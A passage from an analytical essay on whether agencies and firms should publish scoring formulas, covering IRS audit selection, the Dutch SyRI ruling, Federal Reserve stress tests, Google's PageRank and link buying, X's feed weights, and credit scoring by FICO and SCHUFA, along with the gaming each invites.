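Random audits would also show whether a leak had done any harm. Suppose taxpayers with large errors learned the points in Hiniker's example, and half of those who would have reported $201–225 on this line reported $251–300 instead. The lower range would then contain 10% of the returns with large errors and 8% of the others, a ratio of 1.25, and the higher range would contain 30% and 25%, a ratio of 1.2. The two ranges would be almost equally strong signs of a large error. The next random sample would reveal this, and the IRS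 could correct the points, but it could not recover the information the line used to provide.

The leak's cost to the government would depend on what the line recorded. If the line recorded income, taxpayers who reported an extra $50 to lower their scores would also pay tax on that $50, so part of their response would be improvement. If the line had no effect on the tax, their whole response would be gaming.

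A different weakness of random audits is that they subject many honest people to a long and intrusive examination. The IRS carried out the last of the old surveys on returns for 1988, and in 1995 it dropped plans for another after objections in Congress. Its successor, the National Research Program, started with returns for 2001. In between, the agency had no new random sample to update its formulas, so they became outdated no matter how well it kept them secret.

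### The fight over the data

Susan and Philip Long, who studied tax enforcement, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the records of the IRS's random audits. In 1979 a federal appeals court ruled that the IRS had to release the computer tapes if doing so would not identify individual taxpayers. A second case, over copies of the tapes at another agency, had reached the Supreme Court when Congress changed the law in 1981. The amendment lets the IRS withhold its standards for selecting returns, and the data behind them, if the Treasury determines that disclosure would "seriously impair assessment, collection, or enforcement". In *Long v. IRS* (1984), Judge Canby wrote for the appeals court that Congress was clearly targeting the Longs' two cases.

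The IRS wanted judges to accept its word that disclosure would do harm, but the court held that a judge must reach an independent conclusion and that the agency bears the burden of proof. It also held that the judge may examine secret documents in private if public testimony isn't enough. However, it told judges to give weight to the agency's view, since the IRS knows best what someone could do with the data.

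After fourteen years of litigation, Canby (1989), in *Long v. Internal Revenue Service*, upheld the agency's refusal to release the tapes it had used to develop the formulas. The trial judge had found that even part of the data "could easily allow educated insight" into the formulas. This is plausible given Hiniker's description of the method, because a statistician with the same audits could follow the same steps and get similar points. Keeping the formula secret therefore meant keeping the research data secret too, although outsiders could have used those data to check how well the formula worked.

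The IRS has also argued that scores alone could reveal the formula. Legal advice from the IRS (2019) treats a single return's score as one of the selection standards that the 1981 amendment protects. A formula like Hiniker's with twelve lines and eight ranges per line would have 96 entries. Because a score is just a sum of entries, 85 suitably varied returns would be enough to work out how every change of range affects it. A tax adviser would need more in practice, because the boundaries between ranges are also secret, but a firm with thousands of clients would have plenty.

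### What inspectors found

The Government Accountability Office, which inspects federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2015 on the IRS division that audits small businesses and self-employed people. The division used more than 30 methods to find returns worth auditing, and DIF was only one of them. The report found that the division had not clearly defined fair selection and did not consistently document or monitor how staff chose returns. These weaknesses were largely in the human part of the process. The division could have explained how reviewers should make and record decisions without revealing how many points DIF gave any line of a return.

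The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2020 that a related scoring system for large corporations consistently resulted in a high rate of no-change audits, which leave the tax as it was (*The Large Case Examination Selection Method Consistently Results in High No-Change Rates*). In 2025 the inspector general examined newer machine-learning models and concluded that the IRS could make more use of audit results in building them and needed better ways to evaluate their performance.

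A good formula can still have a high no-change rate. Companies may have learned what to avoid, or auditors may have missed errors. An agency that audits further down its list will also find errors in a smaller share of returns, even if the ranking is perfect. The most direct test is to compare the returns the formula selects with a random sample from the same class. If 60% of the selected returns need correcting and 58% of the random ones do, the formula is barely better than choosing at random.

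Secrecy probably made such faults harder for outsiders to notice, but it did not stop inspectors, who have legal access to the agency's records. However, inspectors could check only a few programmes occasionally, and a 2023 study suggests that such checks can miss a lot. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, working with the Treasury, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The gap came mainly from audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers, whom the agency selected using software other than DIF. Using random audits, the researchers found that differences in under-reported tax did not explain the gap.

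Publishing the selection software alone would not have revealed this disparity. The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers had to estimate it from names and addresses and link the estimates to confidential tax records. They mainly needed access to data, which an agency can give to approved researchers without giving it to tax advisers.

### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

A Dutch court had to decide how much secrecy the law allowed for SyRI, a system whose workings even the judges couldn't see. SyRI combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. The authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The government kept SyRI's risk model and indicators secret, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew them.

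In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government had not given them enough verifiable information to establish what the system did, so they could not tell whether it was singling people out because they were poor or had a migrant background. The people it flagged also did not automatically find out. The government did not appeal.

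The ruling does not show that the government was wrong about gaming. People might well have adapted, at least where they could easily change an indicator. But an agency with a useless model could make the same argument as one with a good model, and a court that sees neither the model nor its results can't tell them apart. The American appeals court had avoided this problem by letting judges inspect the IRS's evidence in private.

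### What the Federal Reserve kept secret

In 2009, when investors no longer trusted banks' own reports of their losses, American regulators first tested how large banks would cope with a severe recession. They told ten of the 19 institutions in the test to raise a total of $75 billion. The tests became annual, and since 2020 their results have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold, meaning the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything.

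The extra requirement, called the stress capital buffer, is the fall in a bank's capital ratio during the imagined recession plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. Suppose a bank starts with capital worth 12% of its risk-weighted assets, falls to 9.6% in the test and plans dividends worth 0.6%. Its buffer is 12 − 9.6 + 0.6 = 3%, or $15 billion if its risk-weighted assets are $500 billion. A change that reduced the projected fall by 0.2 percentage points would lower the requirement by $1 billion, whether or not the bank had become safer.

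The estimate combines a scenario with a set of models that convert it into losses. The scenario sets the path of 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices. The Federal Reserve published it by 15 February each year but applied it mainly to balance sheets from the previous 31 December, when banks had not yet seen it. From 2019, the Federal Reserve gave more detail about the models' structure and listed their most important variables, but a bank still could not calculate its own result exactly.

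Daniel Tarullo, the governor who then oversaw bank supervision, defended this secrecy in a 2016 speech. He argued that banks with the full models could rearrange their assets to reduce projected losses without reducing their real risk. He also worried that banks would copy the Federal Reserve's models instead of building their own, and would all overlook the same dangers. Leitner and Williams's model of a regulator that hides its estimate supports his first argument, but only if the regulator can set the pass mark well.

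### Gaming under partial secrecy

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who oversaw bank supervision from 2022 to early 2025, described an actual case of gaming in his speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). In the late 2010s, some banks began buying short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the tests. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But a bank would have had to keep renewing them, and the price would have become prohibitive as a real recession approached.

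Barr uses the case to argue against disclosure, but the banks did this when the full models were still secret. They only had to know that the next scenario would again be a deep recession. In his account, the practice ended when supervisors looked at the contracts and intervened, which they could also do under a public model. The case is good evidence that banks will game a stress test when it is profitable, but weaker evidence that keeping the models secret prevents it.

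Randall Guynn, a lawyer who advised large banks, responded to the case for secrecy by arguing that much of what supervisors call gaming is compliance. A bank that learns which loans need more capital and sells them is doing what banks do under any other capital rule.

Whether he is right in a given case depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose it predicts that property loans would lose 6% in a recession and corporate loans 4%, and a bank moves $10 billion from the first to the second. Its projected loss falls by $200 million. If the predictions are right, its real loss in a recession would fall by the same amount, so the bank is safer. But if property loans would in fact lose 5% and corporate loans 7%, its real loss would rise by $200 million even though its score improves. The bank may not know which case it is in.

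### The decision to publish

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek public comment on its stress-test models and scenarios, and banks' trade associations sued it over the tests' secrecy. In October 2025 its board voted 6–1 for a detailed proposal and published the models with it. According to *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the staff memo behind the vote, the published documents contain each model's equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, and the alternatives that staff considered.

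The banks' case is partly legal. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for securities firms and banks, argued in a joint letter with other groups that disclosure and public comment are critical to compliance with the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. On this view, a formula that decides how much capital a bank must hold is a regulation, and the public has a right to comment on it. Volkova, in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, also quotes practical complaints from Michelle Bowman, the Fed governor in charge of supervision, who criticised "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of any meaningful appeals process.

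Aiken and colleagues expected banks to plan better if they could predict their requirements, and academics and analysts to find errors in the models. They also acknowledged that banks might come to rely on the same models, and that the Federal Reserve might be slower to correct a model while risks built up in the assets the model treated leniently.

Barr (2025), who cast the only vote against the proposals, predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks would buy riskier assets wherever the models underestimated losses, and would make their balance sheets look safer for the test. If many banks bought the same underpriced assets, the danger would spread to the whole financial system. He also expected banks to hold less capital above the minimum. This could happen even if no bank gamed the test. A bank that doesn't know its requirement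 holds extra capital in case the requirement is higher than it expects, so the uncertainty created by secrecy had been making banks safer. The banks regard this extra capital as money they could have lent.

He doubted that public comment would make the models more accurate, because banks have an incentive to report only the errors that raise their requirements. Suppose a model overestimates losses by one percentage point on five types of loan and underestimates them by one point on five others of equal size, so that its total is correct. If banks get the first five corrected and nobody reports the rest, the model will underestimate losses by half a point on average, even though every correction was justified. Academics and investors could point out the other errors, but they have less at stake than the banks and less data about the loans.

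Barr thought the process had already gone this way before any comments arrived. He said the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. Federal Reserve staff expected no material change in total requirements, because a new model of banks' income would largely offset this increase. Barr answered that the income model would rely on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. That objection would hold even if the equations were secret, since any bank can guess that a higher income estimate will help it.

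### Slower models and more predictable scenarios

Disclosure also makes the formula harder to change. The proposal required public comment on any new or redesigned model that could move one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by 0.1. Barr compared this with the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies that the government rescued in 2008. Their regulator had published the full test as a regulation. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, economists in the Federal Reserve system, found in 2015 that the regulator had left its model of mortgage defaults unchanged for years as the market changed, and that the model came to underestimate losses badly.

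This is the closest we have to a track record for a fully public stress test, and it is poor. But the main failure that the economists describe is that the regulator let the model become outdated, which can also happen with a secret model, as it did with the IRS's formulas in the 1990s. The rules on public comment make delays in updating a model more likely, and they apply because the test sets a legal requirement. An agency that could revise a public model every few months would face less of this risk.

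The scenario is easier to protect than the models because the Federal Reserve writes a new one every year. Under the proposal, the Fed would publish a draft scenario around 15 October and apply it to balance sheets from 30 September instead of 31 December. Banks could still comment on the scenario, but they would first see it too late to adjust the main balance sheet to suit it.

However, this protection depends on banks being unable to predict the scenario, and the same proposal made the scenario easier to predict. The Federal Reserve had already published guides to the paths of unemployment and house prices, and it now added guides for seven more variables, including share prices and commercial property prices. A bank that knows the models and can roughly foresee the scenario can prepare well before 30 September. Barr objected to this too, and said that full disclosure was like handing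 out the questions in advance.

Banks saw the draft scenario for the 2026 test in October 2025, before the new date had taken effect, so they had time to adjust their balance sheets before 31 December. Any bank that did so gained little, because the board voted in February 2026 to leave the buffers unchanged until 2027. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed finalizes annual stress test scenarios for large banks* (2026), new requirements could then come from models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented again, calling the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted. The freeze had a real drawback, since 32 banks took a test that did not update their requirements, but this may be limited to the transition.

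The board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They are largely the same as the 2025 proposals, according to the Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline). The Federal Reserve will ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results, so a bank that suddenly takes on more risk will see only half the effect in its next buffer. The Federal Reserve expects the changes together to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half.

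One part of the final rules makes gaming harder. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. A contract that pays out in only one of the shocks will no longer be enough. This defence works even when the method is public, because it changes what a bank has to do to get a good score.

### Why a before-and-after comparison won't be enough

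No agency has run the same test with the formula hidden from some subjects and shown to others. The IRS never published DIF, so nobody knows how much accuracy the formula would lose if it did. The Federal Reserve did publish its models, but it changed many of them at the same time, along with the calendar and the calculation of the buffer. If projected losses fall in 2027, the cause could be gaming, safer banks, a milder scenario or less cautious models. Barr complained that the Federal Reserve acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

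The Federal Reserve could still look for signs that banks were gaming the public models by running a second, secret set of models on the same balance sheets, with no effect on capital requirements. Gaming would make the two sets of results diverge over time, especially for assets that the public models treat leniently. The secret models would have their own errors, but banks would have no reason to exploit them.

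Barr would prefer to go further by separating the whole stress test from capital requirements and setting the buffers by a fixed public rule. Banks would then gain much less from a good result, and the legal argument for publishing the models would disappear. He accepts that fixed buffers would fit individual banks less well. The test results would be more trustworthy, but supervisors could make less use of them. Banks could still game the capital rule, though it would be simpler and public.

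## Search ranking and credit scoring

Google and FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, both tell people roughly what they reward but keep the exact formula secret. This has worked better for credit than for search, mainly because a borrower needs years to build up a record of paying on time, while a website's owner can buy links to it in an afternoon.

### How PageRank made links valuable

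In 1998 Larry Page and Sergey Brin, then graduate students at Stanford, published the formula behind their new search engine. Earlier engines had relied mostly on the words on a page, which its owner could change at will. Page and Brin also counted links from other pages, on the theory that people link to pages they find useful. They called a page's score its PageRank, and calculated it as

*PR*(*A*) = 0.15 + 0.85 × [*PR*(*T*₁)/*C*(*T*₁) + … + *PR*(*T*ₙ)/*C*(*T*ₙ)].

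Here *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the pages that link to page *A*, and *C*(*T*) is the number of links on page *T*. Each page therefore divides most of its score equally among the pages it links to, and a link from a high-scoring page is worth more. Every score depends on other scores, so the computer starts with a guess and recalculates until the scores barely change. A page's score is proportional to how often a surfer would visit it if she followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page. The average page scores about 1.

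Suppose a shop creates 1,000 pages that nobody else links to, and each links only to the shop's main page. Each page has the minimum score of 0.15 and passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so together they add 127.5 to the main page's score. If the main page links back to all 1,000, its score rises to about 460. The shop could also buy a link from a page with a score of 200 and 20 links, which passes on 8.5 through each link, about as much as 67 of the fake pages.

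Page and Brin had thought about this in another 1998 paper, written with Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd. It described a version of PageRank in which the surfer jumps only to chosen pages, and called it "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests". Fake pages are worthless in this version because the surfer never reaches them, so they score zero. A shop could still buy links from pages that the surfer does reach. The four researchers thought this was "well under control since it costs money", but a high rank on Google was soon worth much more than the links cost.

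Google made the trade in links easier by showing users PageRank scores. From 2000, users could install a toolbar that displayed a rounded score, from 0 to 10, for any page they visited. Sellers could then price a link by the score of the page it was on, and buyers could check that score themselves. Google removed the display in 2016, long after it had begun relying on many other signals.

### Published aims and hidden weights

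Google did not publish its later formulas in the same detail. It tells site owners what it wants, such as original and helpful pages, and what it penalizes, such as bought links and hidden text. Since 2015 it has also published the full manual for the people it pays to judge search results. Their ratings don't directly change a page's rank, but Google uses them to decide whether a proposed change to the formula is an improvement. Google made more than 4,700 changes to search in 2022.

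Frequent changes to Google's ranking formula make experiments harder to interpret. If a site's rank rises after its owner rewrites a heading, the cause may be the heading or one of the roughly dozen changes Google makes on an average day. But most of these changes are small and the main ingredients stay the same, so they don't make old knowledge useless the way a new cryptographic key does. A site owner who knows that links help can buy more of them without knowing how much weight the formula gives them.

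The retailer J. C. Penney benefited from this kind of gaming in 2010. The New York Times reported in February 2011 that the company had ranked first for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" for months, helped by links on about 2,000 pages, many of them on unrelated or abandoned sites. Penney denied arranging the links and fired its search consultants. After the newspaper contacted Google, Penney's average position for 59 searches fell from 1.3 to 52 in about ten days. The links had worked even though Google's formula was secret. Google's published rule against buying links helped to end the scheme, because it allowed an outsider to recognise a violation and report it.

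### How much the secrecy achieved

*Secrets from the Algorithm*, an analysis by the search-marketing agency iPullRank, reports that internal Google documentation was publicly available online from 27 March to 7 May 2024 and described 14,014 attributes in 2,596 modules. ProMarket reported that Google confirmed the documents were real but said some might be outdated or incomplete. The documents named data that Google stores about pages and might use in ranking, but didn't give the weights. A writer in Search Engine Land's *Was Google's document 'leak' a strategic move?* compared this to learning a dish's ingredients without the recipe.

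The documents mentioned NavBoost, a system that uses people's clicks on search results. The marketing agency EMSC noted that this seemed to contradict Google's public statements playing down the direct effect of clicks. But Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, had already described NavBoost in court in October 2023, during the US government's antitrust case against Google. Marketers had also suspected for years that clicks mattered, and some had tried to fake them. Secrecy had done more to stop people from checking Google's statements than to hide the use of clicks from those who wanted to exploit it.

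Nobody has shown that the leak made search results worse. This would be hard to show because Google started a large campaign against low-quality pages the same month the documents appeared, and AI-written text was spreading then too.

In the antitrust case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to give qualified competitors some data on users' behaviour and parts of its index, including a spam score for each page, but not its ranking formula. Google has appealed, and argues that spammers with these scores could work out how it detects them. That worry is reasonable, and the IRS protects individual audit scores for the same reason. But sharing the data with competitors who must keep it confidential is much less risky than publishing it.

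The pages that reach the top of the results are a better test of the secrecy. In a study published in 2024, Janek Bevendorff and three colleagues followed 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages were on average more heavily optimised for search engines, had more links that earned the page's owner a commission, and showed signs of lower-quality text. When the search engines changed their formulas to remove such pages, the effect was noticeable but temporary.

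Optimisers have an unusually strong incentive to target product reviews, so other searches probably suffer less. The study also lacks a comparison with a search engine that publishes its weights, which might do worse. But it shows that keeping the formula secret and constantly changing it were not enough to keep pages built for the formula out of the top results. Optimisers could copy whatever already ranked well, so they didn't need to know the weights.

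### Platforms that published their code

In March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code that chooses posts for its main feed. For each post, a model predicts how likely the reader is to respond in various ways. The feed multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The documentation listed these weights in April 2023, among others:

| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
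| Likes the post | 0.5 |
| Reposts it | 1 |
| Replies to it | 13.5 |
| Replies and gets a response from the author | 75 |
| Blocks or mutes the author, or asks to see less | −74 |
| Reports the post | −369 |

Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of liking a friendly post and a 1% chance of replying to it. The post scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185. A provocative post with half the chance of a like but a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.43. Anyone who read the table could see that starting arguments is a way to score higher. They still couldn't calculate a post's score, because X did not publish the trained model that makes the predictions.

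Readers of the code quickly found problems. One part recorded whether the author was Elon Musk, the company's owner. X said it used this only for statistics, and removed it. Other readers noticed that groups could reduce someone's reach by coordinating to mute, block and report them. A public catalogue of security flaws soon listed this method, and according to the entry, attackers had used it in both March and April. The code came out on March 31, so at least some of them had probably found the method without it, but everyone else could see it once the code was published.

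It's hard to tell whether publication increased gaming. Four months later X began sharing advertising revenue with users, based at first on adverts shown among the replies to their posts. That gave people a reason to provoke replies whether or not they had read the code. X also let the published code go out of date, so outsiders couldn't be sure it matched the running system. When it published a new version in January 2026, it left out the weights.

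Reddit, a discussion site, published most of its code for years but kept its "vote fuzzing" code secret. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) quotes a passage explaining that Reddit did this to stop automated accounts from making its ratings useless. Vote fuzzing slightly alters the vote totals people see, so the operator of a fake account can't easily tell whether its votes still count. Reddit could publish how it ranked posts because it withheld the feedback a cheat would need.

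X has a second public formula that tries to make gaming unprofitable. Its Community Notes are short corrections that users write and rate, and both the code and the ratings are public. The formula estimates each rating as

average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

It learns all these values from the ratings, and generally shows a note only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40. If 500 people from one political camp praise a note and everyone else dislikes it, the last term accounts for their ratings and the note's helpfulness stays low. A group that wants to promote a note therefore needs support from people who usually disagree with it. Its members could fake that support by first building a record of rating like their opponents, which takes time. Blocking a note is easier. In simulations published in 2025, Bao Tran Truong and colleagues found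 that a small minority of coordinated raters could keep helpful notes from appearing.

### What American borrowers learn

Fair Isaac, which created the FICO credit score, publishes the categories the score uses and how much each one matters for the typical borrower.

| Category | Approximate weight |
|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% |
| Amounts owed | 30% |
| Length of credit history | 15% |
| New credit | 10% |
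| Mix of types of credit | 10% |

The credit scoring company keeps the exact points in its formula secret. But under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons, and can't just say that the score was too low. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, usually up to four. Suppose an applicant lost 45 points for high card balances, 30 for a short credit history and 10 for recent applications. She would learn those three reasons in that order, but not how many points she lost for each.

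This is enough for her to improve her score by paying off her cards, waiting and not applying for new ones. It also lets her game the score a little. Suppose she has a card with a $1,000 limit, spends $900 on it each month and always pays in full. Her bank reports the balance at the end of the billing period, so she appears to be using 90% of her limit. If she pays $850 the day before the period ends, she appears to be using 5%. Her finances haven't changed, but the new figure arguably describes her better, since she never carries debt from month to month. A newer version of the score, FICO 10T, uses balances from about two years, so one well-timed payment before a loan application counts for less.

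### Renting another person's credit history

A more damaging trick involved authorised users. An American cardholder can let someone else use the account without making that person liable for the debt. Credit bureaus usually add the account's whole history to the authorised user's file. Parents use this to help their children start a credit record, and it helps people whose spouse holds the family's accounts. In the 2000s companies began selling authorised-user status to strangers. The cardholder received a fee, and the buyer, who usually never got a card, had years of on-time payments he hadn't made added to his file.

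Fair Isaac announced in 2007 that its next formula, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. This would have ended the trade in authorised-user status, but it would also have lowered the scores of many people who had not paid for it. Federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders that use credit history to consider a couple's shared accounts, partly because wives had often been left without a credit record of their own. After objections from regulators and members of Congress, Fair Isaac reversed its decision in 2008. FICO 08 counts authorised users but tries to detect those who have paid to be added, using methods the company has not fully explained.

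Federal Reserve economists Kenneth Brevoort, Robert Avery and Glenn Canner later found that a rented credit history could raise scores substantially, especially for people with a short or thin record. Lenders know least about these people, so the false information matters most for them.

The secret test did not end the trade. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission took action against a company that had charged between $325 and $4,000 for each account. Such companies could still find customers partly because a new formula protects only the lenders that adopt it. Most mortgage lenders kept using versions older than FICO 08 for more than a decade, because the two companies that buy most American mortgages required them.

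Buyers didn't need to know how many points FICO assigned to see that a stranger's good record would help them. Hiding the weights didn't close the loophole, because someone could still buy the feature being scored for a few hundred dollars. Hiding the new test may help more, since a seller who knew it could presumably pair buyers with strangers in ways that pass.

### An attempt to reconstruct a German credit score

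SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, long revealed much less. In 2018 two campaign groups, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, tried to reconstruct its formula from volunteers' data in a project called OpenSCHUFA. The project made it easier for people to use their right under EU law to ask companies for the data held on them. Volunteers photographed or scanned their credit records, and software turned the images into data. According to its crowdfunding page, OpenSCHUFA also asked volunteers for their age, gender, country of birth, income and postcode.

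The project led to more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018), but only about one in ten produced a donated report. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* describes how data journalists at Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed roughly 2,000 of these reports. They did not recover the formula, but they found people whom SCHUFA rated as higher risks although their files contained nothing negative, and large differences between versions of the same person's score.

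The volunteers were not typical Germans, since people with a surprising score had more reason to take part. This makes it risky to use them to estimate how common bad scores are. It matters less for reconstructing the formula, because two people with identical data get the same score whether or not they are typical. The bigger problems were that the reports might not contain everything the formula used, and that some events were too rare to measure their effect on the score well. If 5% of 2,000 people had missed a payment, there would be only 100 cases for working out how that effect depends on the amount, the date and everything else in the file.

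The fraudster with 30 SIM cards who beat an African phone-based lender had an easier task than someone checking a formula for unfairness. He could change his inputs and watch the results, and he needed only one profile that the lender would accept. The person checking for unfairness has to know how the formula treats everyone. Keeping a formula secret can therefore prevent an honest investigation without preventing fraud.

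Campaigners can check whether credit scores are accurate even if they don't know the formula. In Austria, the privacy group noyb planned to compare more than 28,000 scores from the credit bureau CRIF with people's actual finances. It said in *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* that the scores seemed to have little or nothing to do with people's financial situation. At that point it had not yet done the full comparison, and it was considering a lawsuit against CRIF.

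SCHUFA has promised a simpler and more transparent credit score, according to Logan's *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026*. The company says the new score adds up points for 12 criteria and that people can check the sum themselves. Several criteria are hard to fake quickly, such as the age of someone's oldest bank account and how long they have lived at their address. They are also hard to improve quickly, so a newcomer to Germany who knows the points may still be able to do little except wait.

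### What European law requires

Since July 2020, EU Regulation 2019/1150 has required search engines and online marketplaces to disclose the main parameters that determine ranking and the relative importance of each. They don't have to publish their algorithms, and they can withhold information that would, with reasonable certainty, allow someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. Under European Commission guidance, a company can't refuse to name its main parameters just because they are commercially sensitive. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation, saying that newer laws overlap with much of it. One of these, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendations in plain language.

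"Reasonable certainty" is a demanding test. Google could probably meet it for the clues that reveal bought links, but not for the fact that links matter, which is already well known. The regulation therefore allows roughly the mix of published aims and hidden weights that Google had already chosen.

EU data-protection law gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment said she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", yet the score it sent her showed very good credit standing.

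An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman Dun & Bradstreet had scored should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Providing all of this would come close to full disclosure.

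The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how much a change in her data would have affected the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

Telling rejected applicants what would have changed the decision may help someone game the score more than the formula would. "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for two years" tells an applicant exactly what to change or lie about. The harm depends on the feature. Applicants can't change their age, and a lender can verify an address, but a lender that scored people on whether they bought felt pads would have to tell applicants that buying them would help. A duty to explain therefore puts pressure on lenders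 to avoid features that are easy to fake.

The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This lets someone outside the company test its claim without making the information public, as in the American case over the IRS's audit data.

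### How often disclosure leads to gaming

The law professors Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky (2018) argue in *The Algorithm Game* that discussions of algorithms wrongly assume a static world. The people being judged change their behaviour to get better treatment, designers respond with corrections, and the cycle repeats. Laws that help or hinder either side have mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and people's freedom to act. Fair Isaac's first plan for authorised users was a countermove that would have hurt innocent spouses in order to stop strangers from cheating.

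The law professors Cofone and Strandburg summarise the four kinds of gaming that Bambauer and Zarsky distinguish. Subjects can avoid being measured, as drivers do when they take a road without a speed camera. They can also change the behaviour that the formula measures, falsify the data directly, or flood the system with false alarms. Cofone and Strandburg think that changed behaviour, in which they include avoidance, is usually the only realistic threat from disclosure. False alarms are expensive to produce, and most subjects can't break into a database to falsify its data. People can lie on an application form, but they can already see from the form what the measurer wants to know.

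They argue that disclosure does harm only when several conditions hold. The formula must use features loosely connected to the quality it is meant to measure. Subjects must be able to change those features and gain more from a better decision than they lose by making the changes. They must also understand the formula well enough to know which changes to combine. Finally, the changes must game the formula rather than improve the quality itself.

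They also point out that measurers can disclose some things, such as what a formula predicts, at almost no risk. Their example is a parole board that wants to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime, but uses a formula that predicts whether the police will arrest him again for any offense. If the board disclosed this, the public could debate whether the substitute is fair, and the prisoner still wouldn't know how to lower his predicted risk. A lender could likewise reveal whether its formula predicts missed payments or the profit from a customer.

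The record of credit scoring mostly supports Cofone and Strandburg. FICO's categories have been public for many years, and the score remains useful to lenders. They also cite Canadian mortgages, where banks disclose how they assess risk, but their claim that applicants can't game features such as income and employment is too strong. In 2015 the Canadian lender Home Capital revealed that it had suspended 45 mortgage brokers over falsified income information. Hiding the formula wouldn't have prevented that, since everyone knows that mortgage lenders care about income.

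They argue less convincingly that a measurer can often list its features safely as long as it hides how it weights them. This hasn't been true for search, because a site owner who knows that links help doesn't need to know by how much. The Kenyan experiment is also evidence against it. When the formula was secret, participants often changed their phone use in the wrong direction, so learning the right direction would have helped them even without the weights. Hiding the weights is most useful when subjects have to trade one feature off against another, or when further improvement takes a lot of work and they need to know when to stop.

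Their argument that complicated formulas are harder to game is stronger, since participants in Kenya responded less to a formula with several parts than the researchers had predicted. But those participants worked alone for a week at a time. Thousands of consultants work on improving search rankings for a living and compare results, and complicated formulas create demand for their advice.

Cofone and Strandburg also count some successful deception as beneficial. Suppose a prisoner who would never hurt anyone hides a drug problem, so the formula no longer predicts that he will be arrested again. His deception leads the parole board to the decision it would have wanted. Bambauer and Zarsky accept that gaming can improve accuracy, but only in rare cases. They are probably right about most cases, because people with bad prospects have at least as much reason to lie as people whom the formula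 has scored wrongly.

*The Algorithm Game* describes search better, and Cofone and Strandburg describe credit better. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale made the same distinction in a 2014 article that Cofone and Strandburg quote, writing that the signals used in credit evaluation are much harder to fabricate than the links that could fool a search engine. Authorised-user accounts are an exception consistent with this reasoning, because for a time they made a good credit history almost as easy to buy as a link.

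### Hiding a formula from competitors

Companies often defend secrecy by arguing both that subjects would game the formula and that competitors would copy it. When Consumers Union asked for the scoring models of four large American insurers, the insurers successfully argued that the models were trade secrets and that secrecy benefited the public. Cofone and Strandburg warn that measurers may exaggerate the threat of gaming to avoid scrutiny. A company with a poor formula has the most reason to hide it, and its warnings about gaming will also be true if the formula's features are only loosely connected to what the company claims to measure.

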